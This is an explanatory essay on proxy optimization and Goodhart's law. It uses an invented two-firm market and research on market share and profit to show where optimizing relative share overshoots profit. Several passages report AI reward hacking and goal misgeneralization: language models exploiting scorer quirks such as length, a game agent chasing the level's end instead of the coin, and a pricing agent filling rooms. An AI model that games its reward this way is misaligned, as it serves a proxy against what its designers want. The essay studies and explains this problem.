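# Training an AI on a proxy such as relative market share, and teaching it when to stop

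## Relative market share as a stand-in for profit: a worked example

Proxy optimization means increasing a measurable quantity as a stand-in for something people care about that is harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, people count steps as a proxy for health, and governments watch GDP as a proxy for welfare. Neth collects these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and grants that proxies are useful for making decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. But proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

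The problem matters for AI because training a system mostly means making a number go up. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and that a person has to write a reward function that encourages the behaviour they want. That function is easy to get wrong. For example, a football-playing agent that earns an extra reward for touching the ball might, Murphy notes, learn to touch it over and over instead of playing to win.

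The goal is what the designer really wants. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer optimizes in place of the goal because the two have been correlated. A heuristic is a rule of action that usually serves the goal. For example, a company whose goal is yearly profit might train a system to set its prices and advertising budget. It might put relative market share into the reward as a proxy, and its managers may have followed the heuristic "gain share" for decades.

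Often the company should simply reward profit, which its accountants already measure. But profit can arrive years after the decisions that produced it, and a firm that spends heavily to win customers will show poor profits in the years when that spending is wise. A system that learned only from this year's profit would cut the spending. Market share responds sooner, which is a decent reason to use it but also leads people to trust it too much.

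### Why firms watch relative market share

Market share is a firm's sales as a fraction of all sales in its market. It is hard to interpret by itself. Marketing Dictionary's *Relative Market Share* points out that a firm with 25% could be a powerful leader in one market and a distant second in another. Relative market share (RMS) distinguishes these cases by dividing the firm's share by that of its largest competitor. If the firm has 25% and its largest competitor has 10%, its RMS is 2.5. If the competitor has 60%, its RMS is about 0.42. An RMS above 1 means the firm leads the market. The size of the market cancels out, so a firm can calculate its RMS from its own sales and its largest competitor's.

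The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made the measure famous. In his 1970 essay *The Product Portfolio*, BCG's founder Bruce Henderson wrote that high margins and high market share "go together". He explained this by the experience curve, the tendency of a producer's costs to fall as it gains experience making a product. On this reasoning, the market leader has the lowest costs, which help it extend its lead. Henderson's growth-share matrix sorted a company's products by market growth and RMS to guide managers on which to fund and which to drop. At its height, around 1980, about half of the Fortune 500 used the matrix or something based on it, according to BCG. Whether the link between share and profit holds up in real data has long been disputed.

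Henderson also wrote that a firm has to earn or buy a high market share, and that buying it takes extra investment. If share were free, a firm would rarely regret gaining more. But a firm that cuts prices to win its rival's customers also gives the discount to the customers it already had, and the last customers to switch are usually the ones who liked the rival best.

### An invented market with one rival

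The following market is invented, and so is every figure in it. Customers spend $1,000m a year. There are two firms. The firm that trains the system has share s (a number between 0 and 1), and its only rival has the rest, so

RMS = s / (1 − s).

The firm's margin, meaning profit as a fraction of its sales, also depends on its share:

margin = 0.04 + 0.4s − 0.4s².

The first term is a small margin that the firm earns at any size. The second stands for the benefits of scale and experience, which grow with share. The third stands for the cost of winning and keeping ever more reluctant customers; it is negligible for a small firm and heavy for a dominant one. Sales are 1,000 × s, in millions of dollars, so yearly profit is

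profit = 1,000 × s × margin = 40s + 400s² − 400s³.

These formulas describe a firm that has settled at a given share. They leave out uncertainty and the time the firm takes to reach that share.

Invented figures for the firm at eight different shares:

| Share | RMS | Margin | Profit ($m a year) | Profit from one more point of share ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 7.6% | 7.6 | +1.08 |
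| 20% | 0.25 | 10.4% | 20.8 | +1.52 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 12.4% | 37.2 | +1.72 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 13.6% | 54.4 | +1.68 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 14.0% | 70.0 | +1.40 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 12.4% | 86.8 | +0.12 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 7.6% | 68.4 | −2.12 |
| 95% | 19.00 | 5.9% | 56.1 | −2.83 |

The last column is the slope of the profit curve at each share. Differentiating the profit formula and dividing by 100, to get from whole units of share to percentage points, gives

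profit per extra point = 0.4 + 8s − 12s² (in $m).

In this expression, an extra point of share adds $10m of sales, on which the firm earns its margin, but it also changes the margin on all existing sales. At a 90% share, the new sales earn $0.76m (7.6% of $10m), while the margin on the existing $900m of sales falls by 0.32 percentage points, which costs the firm $2.88m. Profit therefore falls by $2.12m, as shown in the table.

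### Where the firm should stop

Profit per extra point of share rises at first, because the benefits of scale are still building up. It peaks where its slope, 8 − 24s, is zero, which is at s = 1/3. At a share of 33%, one more point is worth about $1.73m, and each point after that is worth less than the one before. These diminishing returns are no reason to stop, because even at 50% the next point adds $1.4m in profit.

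The margin peaks at a 50% share, where its slope, 0.4 − 0.8s, is zero. At that share, the firm keeps 14% of its sales, or $70m, as profit.

Whether the firm should go further depends partly on what else it could do with its people and money. Suppose the effort that wins one point of share would earn $1m if spent on another product. Then the firm should stop once a point is worth less than $1m. Setting 0.4 + 8s − 12s² equal to 1 gives a share of 58%, where profit is $79.8m. Profit in this market would keep growing for about another 13 points, but the firm as a whole would earn less, because those points would add about $7m and the same effort would earn about $13m elsewhere.

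(The equation has a second solution, near 9%. Below that share, too, a point is worth less than $1m, because the firm is still too small to benefit from scale. So the simple rule "stop when the next point earns less than $1m" would halt a newcomer on its first day. A rule for stopping has to tell a firm that is past its best from one that has hardly started.)

If the firm has no better use for its effort, it should continue until an extra point of share adds no profit. Setting 0.4 + 8s − 12s² equal to zero gives s = 0.713. This is the turning point, the value of the proxy at which the goal is highest. Here the firm has a 71% share, an RMS of about 2.5 and a profit of $86.9m. Pushing the proxy further is overoptimization, because gaining more share then reduces profit, even before counting the effort of gaining it.

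Profit declines slowly at first. It falls back to $70m, its level at a 50% share, only when the share reaches 89%. Past that point, a firm that began at 50% would have made more profit by staying there.

People who say that a metric "stops working" conflate diminishing returns, a reversal, and ending up worse off than at the start. Here, diminishing returns begin at 33%, the reversal comes at 71%, and the firm is worse off than at its start only beyond 89%. A firm that mistakes diminishing returns for a reversal stops at 33% and gives up more than half of the available profit, while one that waits until it is visibly worse off than at its start has already lost everything it gained after 50%.

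### Worse than what?

The 89% threshold, unlike the turning point, depends on where the firm started. Researchers build this difference into their definitions of reward hacking, which classify the same case differently.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a 2022 definition by Skalse and co-authors, under which a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one that scores higher on the proxy does worse on the goal. RMS is hackable in the invented market, regardless of the starting point, because a 90% share has a higher RMS but a lower profit than a 71% share.

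Laidlaw and co-authors compare with the start. They begin from a base policy, the behaviour from which training sets out and under which proxy and goal were seen to correlate ("correlate" has a precise statistical meaning here). In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives, the proxy is hackable if

J(policy that maximizes the proxy) < J(base policy),

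where J is how much of the goal a policy achieves on average. In the invented market, maximizing RMS means driving the rival out completely. RMS then grows without limit, and the firm ends up with the whole market at a margin of 4%, which is a profit of $40m. If it started at 50%, with $70m, that is reward hacking. If it started at 30%, with $37.2m, it isn't, since the firm is $2.8m better off than before. The dividing line is a starting share of about 32%.

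Neth gives a similar example. Suppose that people care about happiness and beauty equally, that resources are limited, and that someone maximizes only happiness because beauty is hard to measure. The result is about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, whatever the starting point. The total therefore falls from 6 if society started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

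For most purposes, the comparison with the start is the more useful definition of reward hacking, because it shows whether training did any good and because a designer can usually observe the base policy but seldom the best possible one. But it is a low bar. The firm that went from 30% to 100% passes, even though it earns about $47m a year less than it would have at the turning point. A company that only checks whether the system has made things worse will not notice that loss.

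### What the correlation cannot tell

Suppose the firm's managers have records from years in which its share was 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. They plot profit against share and get a nearly straight line, with a correlation of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. (With RMS in place of share, the correlation is 0.989, because RMS curves upward as share grows.) Few relationships in business look this good, but a high correlation alone doesn't make share a safe target.

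The line rises by about $1.58m for each point of share. If the managers extend it to 90%, they get a profit of $133m, but the formula gives $68.4m. The gap arises because the correlation describes only the range it comes from. Errors in the records don't cause it, and more records from the same range would not help much. Managers who had seen only shares of 75 to 95%, in steps of five points, would have found a correlation of −0.97 and concluded just as confidently that gaining share reduces profit.

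Language models show a related pattern. A second model, trained on human judgements, often scores the first one's answers, and that score is the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a high score goes with real quality early in training, until strong optimization pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were scarce in the scorer's training data. The score then becomes unreliable, and superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone start to dominate it. The invented market is in one way a cleaner case, because RMS is measured accurately at every market share, including the 9.00 at 90%, and only its connection to profit reverses.

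RMS is a worse reward than plain share because it rewards each extra point of share more as share grows, even when that point reduces profit. The slope of s / (1 − s) is 1 / (1 − s)², which is 4 at a share of 50% and 100 at 90%. The reward for a small gain in share is therefore 25 times as large at 90% as at 50%, while the effect of an extra point on profit falls from a gain of $1.4m to a loss of $2.12m. Going from 90% to 91% raises RMS by 1.11, which is more than the 0.89 the firm got for climbing from 10% to 50%, even though that climb added $62m to its yearly profit.

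The reward accelerates because relative share divides the firm's share by its rival's, which shrinks as the firm grows. Rewarding plain share would instead give the system the same reward for every point gained. The system would still go on to 100%, because neither reward formula changes at 71%.

### Margin is a proxy too

An obvious fix is to reward something closer to profit. Margin looks like a good candidate because it is calculated from profit and falls when the firm overspends on market share, so a system that maximizes margin will never end up at a 90% share.

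It will stop at 50%. Profit there is $70m, compared with $86.9m at the turning point, so the firm gives up $16.9m a year. The margin at the turning point is lower, about 12.2%, but the firm earns it on $713m of sales instead of $500m. Margin doesn't measure the size of the business, much as RMS doesn't measure the cost of that size. In the table, the margin is 7.6% at both 10% and 90%, but profit is nine times as high at 90%.

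This is a milder failure than the one RMS produces, and a firm might reasonably prefer it. A system that stops too early misses a gain the firm could have made, whereas one that never stops can undo gains the firm has already made. But margin is still a proxy, and so is profit in a single year if the owners care about the value of the company over twenty years. The invented example treats yearly profit as the goal because it has to pick one.

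### A proxy in the reward and a heuristic in the system

So far the fault has been in the reward, because the designer used relative market share instead of profit. A system can go wrong in nearly the same way even when the reward is correct.

Suppose the company rewards the system for actual profit, but trains it only on markets where the firm's share is between 10 and 50% and gaining share always raises profit. A system that has learned to weigh the benefits of scale against the cost of reluctant customers will earn a high reward, but so will one that has learned only to gain share. If both gain share equally well, their rewards are identical and training can't favor one over the other. Their behavior will differ only when the company uses the system in a market where its share is already 80%.

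This is called goal misgeneralization: the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a well-known case in which a video-game agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which had been strongly correlated with getting the coin during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to that corner does nearly as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese. Including a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not correct this, because if they are rare enough, the mouse loses too little reward for training to change its behavior.

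In both of these cases, the environment changed and the agent had no part in the change, but with market share, the firm's own success carries it past the turning point. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the nearest parallel, an experiment from earlier research with a simulated woodcutter. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward, so it learned to chop as fast as possible. Once it became good at chopping, it felled every tree, went through a long stretch with no reward, and only then found a sustainable pace. The agent could recover because it kept learning, so a pricing system that stops learning once it is in use could not recover in the same way.

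Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, simulated two competing hotels with 100 rooms each. An agent set one hotel's prices and was rewarded for revenue, with no separate reward for filling rooms. In the first trial it still charged the lowest available price, 100, every day, filling 98% of its rooms and earning 98.3 per available room. After more exploration it filled about 95% at an average price near 109, earning about 104 per available room. In the final experiments, the rival hotel's fixed pricing rule, facing a better-behaved opponent, filled 77% of its rooms at an average price of about 141 and earned 108 per available room. Filling rooms is a fair heuristic for a hotel, but here it seems to have kept the agent from holding rooms back for guests who would pay more. This is weaker evidence than the coin example because the agent did poorly in the market it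 trained on, and an equally good explanation is that it hadn't finished learning.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes a goal that the designer specified wrongly from one that the system learned wrongly, and adds that both can happen at once. The distinction is useful in training because the two problems need different fixes. If RMS is in the reward, the company has to change the reward or limit how strongly training optimizes for it. If the system has learned "gain share" as a heuristic, changing the reward won't help until the training includes markets where gaining share is a mistake. In the invented example, those are markets where the firm already has a share above 71%.

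## What the evidence says about market share and profit

Before building a proxy into a reward, a designer should find out whether raising it causes the goal to rise, how strongly, and over what range. Nobody has checked this for many proxies, but researchers have argued for half a century about whether market share raises profit. The best recent estimates suggest that gaining share raises profit slightly on average, by much less than the early correlations implied, and lowers it for some firms.

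### Why a larger share might raise profit

A firm that sells more units can spread fixed costs, such as a factory or an advertising campaign, over more of them, so each unit costs less. These savings are called economies of scale. Henderson's experience curve adds a second saving, which grows with the total number of units the firm has ever produced. A market leader with both advantages can charge the same price as its rivals and make more profit on each sale.

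A large firm can also bargain. Suppliers will cut prices to keep a big customer, and shops can't easily do without a brand their customers expect to find. *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit* (Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego, 2022) gives the example of PepsiCo, which uses its leading share in snacks to get better shelf space in American retail chains. The paper adds that buyers who can't judge a product's quality for themselves may take its popularity as a sign of quality.

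Using market share as a proxy for profit also means using it as a proxy for scale, experience and bargaining power, because share itself is not the source of low costs. Scale and experience depend on volume, and a firm with 5% of an enormous market may produce more than a firm with 60% of a small one. Bargaining power depends on who else the supplier or the shop could deal with.

The figures that made the case famous came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database on the strategies and results of individual business units. In 1975 Robert Buzzell, Bradley Gale and Ralph Sultan reported that a market share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a return on investment (ROI, profit as a percentage of the money invested) about 5 points higher. *An Empirical Examination of the "Rule of Three"* (Uslay, Altintig and Winsor, 2010) cites a later estimate by Buzzell and Gale of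 about 3.5 points.

ROI equals margin multiplied by sales per dollar invested, so a larger share could be associated with a higher ROI through either one. Farris, Parry and Webster (1989), in *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship*, examined 2,124 PIMS businesses and found that margin accounted for almost all of the link. The largest part of the margin difference was associated with high-share businesses spending less on purchases relative to sales. Bargaining power would produce this pattern, since a big buyer pays less for the same inputs. So would making more parts in-house, which reduces purchases, or charging higher prices, which increases sales for the same purchases.

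### A correlation that share need not have caused

A firm can't conclude from the PIMS figures that it would raise its ROI by gaining share. Something else may have raised both. Take an invented case in which every business has a quality score q, and (in percent)

share = 10 + 5q

ROI = 10 + 2.5q.

In this example, quality raises both market share and ROI, but share has no effect on ROI. A business with two more points of quality has 10 more points of share and 5 more points of ROI, which matches the 1975 finding exactly. Share and ROI would be perfectly correlated until a firm tried to exploit the correlation. If a firm uses discounts to win 10 points of share, its quality stays the same and its ROI falls by the cost of the discounts.

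High profit can also lead to high market share. A profitable business has money for advertising, new products and more salespeople, all of which can win it customers. If this is why profit and share go together, a firm that sacrificed profit to gain share would be giving up what had helped other firms grow.

Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities since the 1980s. Jacobson and Aaker used the PIMS data in *Is Market Share All That It's Cracked Up to Be?* (1985) and concluded that third factors accounted for much of the association. They still found a direct effect of share on ROI, but it was much smaller than earlier studies had reported. In *Distinguishing among Competing Theories of the Market Share Effect* (1988), Jacobson also allowed for unmeasured factors and could not distinguish the effect of share from zero. *Unobservable Effects and Business Performance* (1990) lists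 corporate culture, access to scarce resources, management skill and luck among the possible factors.

If share causes profit, businesses with a high share this year should tend to earn more in later years than their other characteristics would predict. *Discontinuities, Value Delivery, and the Share-Return Association* (Anterasian and Phillips, 1988) tested this with annual US Federal Trade Commission records for 1974 to 1977, covering 1,046 businesses in 141 markets, and repeated the analysis on 396 PIMS businesses. Earlier share never had a significant positive effect on later profit. The trade commission's records were valuable because most of the evidence on both sides had come from PIMS, and a peculiarity of that database could have skewed it all.

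Anterasian and Phillips attribute the correlation to skill at giving customers something they value at a reasonable cost, which brings both share and profit. A change in technology, regulation or relative prices can make that skill obsolete, so a high share today is a poor guide to later profit. Their result is evidence against a quick effect of share on profit, but weaker evidence against a slow one, because the benefits of experience could take more than four years to appear. The study could also have missed a small effect.

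### How large is the effect?

*An Analysis of the Market Share-Profitability Relationship* (Szymanski, Bharadwaj and Varadarajan, 1993) combined 276 findings from 48 studies in a meta-analysis and found that market share had a positive effect on profitability on average. The size of the effect depended heavily on the studies' methods. In studies that accounted for the intangible strengths of particular firms, or that used businesses outside PIMS, the relationship was so much weaker that, on average, it could have been an artifact of the method.

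*When Does Market Share Matter?* (Edeling and Himme, 2018) combined 863 estimates from 89 studies of how financial performance changes with market share. The average elasticity was 0.132, meaning that a 1% increase in share, say from 20% to 20.2%, goes with an improvement of about 0.13% in financial performance. These studies measured performance as a rate such as ROI or with a stock-market measure, not as total profit.

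Suppose a business has a 20% share and an ROI of 20%. With an elasticity of 0.132, growing to a 30% share would raise its ROI to about 21.1%, compared with 25% under the 1975 PIMS figure. Even the smaller gain may be too high, because the average elasticity includes studies that dealt poorly with common causes of share and profit.

In *Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability*, a summary of their work, Edeling and Himme report that 18% of the estimates were negative. They compare the average with those other researchers found for brand strength (0.33) and customer relationships (0.72), and suggest dividing a marketing budget in the same proportions: 61% for customer relationships, 28% for the brand and 11% for share. This advice leaves out the cost of each improvement. If 1% more share cost a tenth as much as 1% better customer relationships, share would be the better investment.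 Someone choosing between proxies needs to know how much improving each one would help the goal and how much that improvement would cost.

In the most careful single study, Bhattacharya and colleagues followed 244 US-listed firms from 2000 to 2013, using 3,058 yearly records. They related each firm's share in one year to its profit in the next, holding constant the firm's size, its spending on advertising and research, and the growth of its market. Because they compared each firm with itself over time, their method removes any cause of both share and profit that stays the same, such as a long-standing reputation, but not one that changes, such as a new chief executive who improves everything. The elasticity was 0.137, or 0.159 with a statistical correction for remaining common causes. The effect was also positive when they compared industries that a bankrupt firm had left with industries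 without such an exit. A rival's exit can increase the survivors' shares even if they haven't improved, so this result makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to good management.

These results make an effect of exactly zero unlikely, at least for large American firms in recent decades. They also give little support to BCG's original reason for recommending share. Market power, perceived quality and efficiency together accounted for 77% of the effect. Of that part, 63% came through market power, 34% through perceived quality and only 3% through efficiency. Share did improve efficiency among young firms and service firms, which may have more to learn or find it easier to change how they work. The figure for market power is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers measured it by how much more profit a firm earned than was normal in its industry at the same costs, and a firm with a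 better product would also score well on that measure.

A correctly calculated average can still mislead a designer. Edeling and Himme found that share mattered more for manufacturers than for service firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues found the opposite and traced the difference to banks, which made up 92% of the service firms in the earlier sample. When they used only banks, they reproduced the earlier result. In their own data, a larger share reduced banks' profits by making them less efficient, while other service firms gained more from share than manufacturers did. A hotel chain that used the earlier average for service firms would have been relying mostly on data from banks.

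### Where more share stops paying

The effect of market share on profit depends on how a firm gains that share. Bhattacharya and colleagues looked separately at years in which a firm cut its average prices and its share went up, which they call buying share. The effect of share on profit was significantly lower in those years, and they conclude that buying share does not pay. Fewer than 7% of their records showed a firm buying share, so the positive average effect comes almost entirely from firms that won or kept their customers in other ways.

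This should worry anyone who plans to reward a pricing system for market share. Such a system has few ways to improve the product, and its obvious way to gain customers is to charge less. It would mostly be doing what a small minority of firms in the data did, and those firms had worse results than the others. Even an excellent estimate of how market share affects profit would not apply to the system, because the estimate comes mostly from firms that did not rely on lower prices.

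In the 1970s, Folgers, a Procter & Gamble brand that had been strong in the western United States, used its pricing to take share from Maxwell House in the east. It kept the share it gained, but Harvard Business Review's *Your brand's best strategy* reports that the campaign effectively wiped out profits in the whole market for roast and ground coffee until the early 1990s. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a firm can reach its target for market share, hold on to it, and still wait well over a decade for the profit.

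More share can hurt a small firm too. Among firms that specialized in a narrow group of customers, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that a larger share reduced profit, mainly by lowering perceived quality. If a maker of expensive shoes starts selling to everyone, its shoes lose some of the exclusivity that its first customers paid for.

*Profitability and market share* (Schwalbach, 1991) provides the nearest real counterpart, for very large firms, to the turning point in the invented market. Using PIMS data, Schwalbach found that a straight line described the relationship between market share and profitability poorly. Businesses with very large shares were often less profitable, and ROI fell once share passed a point between 65 and 70%.

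That range is close to the 71% at which profit peaks in the invented market, but Schwalbach studied where ROI peaks, and ROI is a rate, like the margin. At that peak, the next dollar invested still earns as much as the average dollar, so total profit keeps rising for a while if the firm keeps investing as it grows. In the invented market, too, profit keeps rising after the margin peaks. A real firm that stopped at Schwalbach's critical share might be stopping too early if its goal was profit and it had no better use for the money.

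Uslay and colleagues also found that the advantages of leadership diminished when a firm's share became excessive. Their study covered more than 160 industries and tested a theory that mature markets settle into three large general firms surrounded by small specialists. The worst performers were firms in the middle, which were too big to be specialists (under 5% of the market, in this theory) and too small to compete with the large general firms. The curve relating share to profit may therefore have a dip as well as a peak. If a successful specialist tried to become a large general firm, its profit would fall first, and a system that stopped at the first fall would never test whether profit was higher beyond the dip.

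Nobody should expect the average elasticity to reveal such turns. An elasticity of 0.137 corresponds to the formula

profit = constant × share^0.137,

which flattens as share grows but never comes down. Fitting it to data can show that profit tends to rise with share over the range the data cover. It can't locate a turning point, because the formula doesn't have one. The firms in the 2022 study had an average share of less than 7%, and the largest had 77%, so there was little to learn from near the top of the range in any case. As early as 1975, Bloom and Kotler, in *Strategies for High Market-Share Companies*, warned that some firms might already be at or past the point where the costs and risks of more share outweighed the gains.

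The study also found that share of revenue predicted later profit, with an elasticity of 0.151, but share of units sold did not (0.009). This makes sense because a firm that cuts its price by 20% and sells 20% more units loses 4% of its revenue. Training an AI on unit share would reward it for that price cut.

Relative measures predicted profit even better, with elasticities of 0.222 for share relative to the market leader and 0.392 for share relative to the three largest firms combined. This supports BCG's preference for comparing a firm with its competitors, but it doesn't make relative market share a safer target, because the study measured how well these figures predict profit when nobody is training a system to maximize them.

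### Managers who paid to beat a rival

People pursue market share too far even when they can see that it lowers profit. In *Competitor Orientation*, Armstrong and Collopy (1996) report experiments with 1,016 subjects, most of them MBA students with work experience. Each subject played the marketing manager of a fictional firm and chose between a low price, which would earn the firm $40m over five years, and a high price, which would earn $80m. Some subjects also learned how each price would affect the firm's competitor.

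| Information about the rival | Rival's profit at the low price | Rival's profit at the high price | Subjects who chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 14% of 65 |
| The low price would inflict a loss on it | −$100m | $40m | 34% of 139 |
| Only the low price would beat it | $20m | $160m | 60% of 60 |

The firm's own profits were identical in every version. Six professors of economics and finance looked at the versions with a rival, and all agreed that the high price maximized profit. One subject who chose the low price wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors."

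Crushing a rival with a low price could raise profits after the five years are over, so Armstrong and Collopy also tested a version that stated profits over 20 years. Of the subjects who had no information about the rival, 12% chose the less profitable option, compared with 45% and 30% in the two versions that included it. In another variation, the five years had already passed, every competitor had survived, and subjects had to decide which of two managers to keep. The managers' divisions would now sell for almost the same price, so neither strategy had left the company with a more valuable business. Of 167 subjects, 43% kept the manager who had earned less profit.

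Armstrong and Collopy describe an earlier experiment that shows especially clearly how seeing a rival's earnings affects people's choices. Two players each chose black or red. Both earned 8 points if both chose black and 5 if both chose red. If they chose differently, the player who chose red earned 2 and the other earned 1. Against a player who chose black, choosing red therefore meant earning 2 points instead of 8 in order to finish one point ahead. When players saw only their own earnings, about a third of choices were red. When they also saw the other player's earnings, the share rose to almost 90% in the last 20 rounds.

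Business education didn't stop subjects from choosing the less profitable option and may have encouraged it. Of those just starting a management program, 38% chose it, compared with 55% of those who had taken courses in strategic planning, although the groups also differed in other ways. Reading an article that recommended the experience curve raised the share who chose it from 45% to 59%. A neutral description of the curve made no difference in one test and a small difference in another.

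These were quick decisions on paper, and some subjects may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Armstrong and Collopy therefore looked for the same effect in 20 large American companies, whose managers had described their pricing goals in interviews around 1950. The more a company's goals focused on market share, the lower its return on investment tended to be from 1947 to 1955 (a correlation of −0.43) and in each of the next three nine-year periods. Four of the six companies with market share as their only goal later failed, while all four with profit as their only goal survived.

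The companies came from different industries, however. DuPont and General Electric were at the profit end of the scale, and a meatpacker, a grocery chain and a steelmaker were at the other. The correlation was strongest, at −0.54, in the years before the interviews. Armstrong and Collopy take this as evidence that poor results hadn't driven companies to adopt share goals. It could equally mean that some industries were always less profitable and also happened to favor share goals, in which case industry would be another common cause. Bhattacharya and colleagues later used the text of firms' annual reports to measure how much they focused on competitors, and found that this focus did not materially change the link between share and profit. The experiments are good evidence that people will give up profit to beat a rival, but it is much less certain how much this costs real companies.

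The experiments point to a particular risk in using relative measures as rewards. Relative market share (RMS) rises when the rival's sales fall, even if the firm's own sales and profit stay the same. Rewarding a system for RMS therefore encourages it to make the choice that the subjects made, and companies give people a similar incentive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are U.S. Managers Superstitious about Market Share?* criticizes the fact that executives' pay often depends partly on market share.

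### When low profit now is an investment

Giving up profit for share can still be a sensible investment. Some products have network effects, which means each user gets more out of the product when more people use it. A messaging service with no users is worthless, so its owner may have to give it away for years before it can charge anyone. Other products have switching costs. Once a company has trained its staff on one supplier's software, changing supplier is expensive, so that supplier can raise its price. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share was worth more to firms in industries with higher switching costs.

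The invented market illustrates why current profit and margin are poor guides in such cases. Suppose the firm has a 50% share and can reach 60% by offering discounts for a year, which cuts that year's profit from $70m to $40m. Once it has settled at 60%, it earns $81.6m a year, so it recovers the lost $30m in less than three years. A system that learned only from the first year's profit would reject the investment. One that maximized margin would reject it over any time horizon, because margin peaks at a 50% share.

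But a campaign to gain share pays off in the long run only if yearly profit at the larger share, once the discounts end, is higher than it was before. If the firm spends the same $30m to go from 70% to 80%, its yearly profit falls from $86.8m to $83.2m, and it never gets the money back.

A strategy of building market share first and raising prices later also needs a reason for customers to stay when the price goes up. In *How Do Firms Build Market Share?*, Fitzgerald and Priolo used American supermarket data to test the common view that firms attract customers with low markups (the gap between price and cost) and raise them once the customers are locked in. Food brands that successfully entered a new region gained a lot of share in their first four years, but their markups stayed flat. Shoppers can easily switch food brands, so this doesn't refute the view for software or messaging, but it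 does show that a growing share is no proof that higher prices will follow. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should You Use Market Share as a Metric?* offers a check for network effects. If nobody can explain in simple terms how consumers would benefit from the industry having fewer firms, the product probably has no network effect.

Wise and foolish investments can look the same in their first year, and a manager who is losing money can always ask for more time. A company that accepts the long-run argument should therefore write down beforehand what will allow it to earn more later and by what date the higher profit should appear.

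### Questions to ask about a proposed proxy

The history of market share suggests what to ask about any other proxy before training a system on it.

- If someone raises the proxy deliberately, does the goal rise too? Past records can't fully answer this. A small trial often can: the company could lower prices in a few randomly chosen regions and compare profits there with profits elsewhere.
- How will the system raise the proxy? The trial should use the same means that the system will have. Share won with a better product is no guide to share won with a discount.
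- How far do the data reach, and how far could the system go? Beyond the shares that the firm has actually had, any forecast of profit is a guess.
- Does the formula allow for a turning point? Someone who fits only straight lines, or a single elasticity, won't find one.
- Do the data come from firms like this one? An average across industries may be a poor guide to a niche firm or a bank.
- Can the proxy go up because someone else is doing worse? A relative measure can, and the system may learn to bring that about.
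- When should the goal respond? Without a date, no result can ever count against the proxy. With a date that is too early, the company will reject good investments.

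## Why an optimizer does not stop by itself

Suppose a company trains its pricing system to raise relative market share (RMS) without first checking how far profit rises with share. The training procedure tries variations on the current policy, makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, and stops only when no variation it can find earns more reward. In the invented market, profit peaks at a share of about 71%. Going from 71% to 72% lowers profit very slightly but raises RMS from 2.45 to 2.57, so the procedure treats that step as an improvement, like every step before it.

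The fall in profit will show up in the company's accounts, but the accounts don't affect training unless someone includes them in the reward. A better algorithm would only reach a 90% share sooner. Even a system that could forecast the fall perfectly would earn more reward by increasing its market share anyway.

This explains why the system keeps optimizing, but not why profit starts to fall. A goal can also level off or rise more slowly while its proxy keeps rising.

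### Four ways a correlation breaks

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause such a collapse, some of which are much more dangerous than others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a holding company wants to invest in the best of its many businesses and picks the ones with the highest market shares. Some lead because they are well run, and others because their main rival had a strike that year. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much to discount such a lead. If skill and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of any lead is luck on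 average. A business that scores 8 points above average is probably about 4 points above average in skill, and one that scores 12 above is probably about 6 above. The lucky leaders will disappoint the company, but a higher score still predicts more skill, so noise of this kind never makes the goal fall.

When the noise in a score has heavy tails, enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve. An extreme score can then be more likely to come from such an error than from extraordinary skill, so expected skill can fall back towards the average as the score rises.

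In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Often the assumed relationship was too simple all along. The managers' straight line, for example, left out the −400s³ term in the invented market's profit formula. At a 30% share, that term subtracts $10.8m, which is easy to overlook beside the $48m from the other two terms. At 90%, it subtracts $291.6m. The relationship itself may also change at some boundary. If a competition authority banned discounts by any firm with more than 60% of its market, the managers couldn't learn the effect from smaller firms' records.

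Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, if product quality drives both market share and profit, a firm might use discounts to gain share without improving quality. Profit can then fall from the first discount, with no turning point before which gaining share helps. A holding company that merely picks businesses with high share avoids this problem because it also gets their quality.

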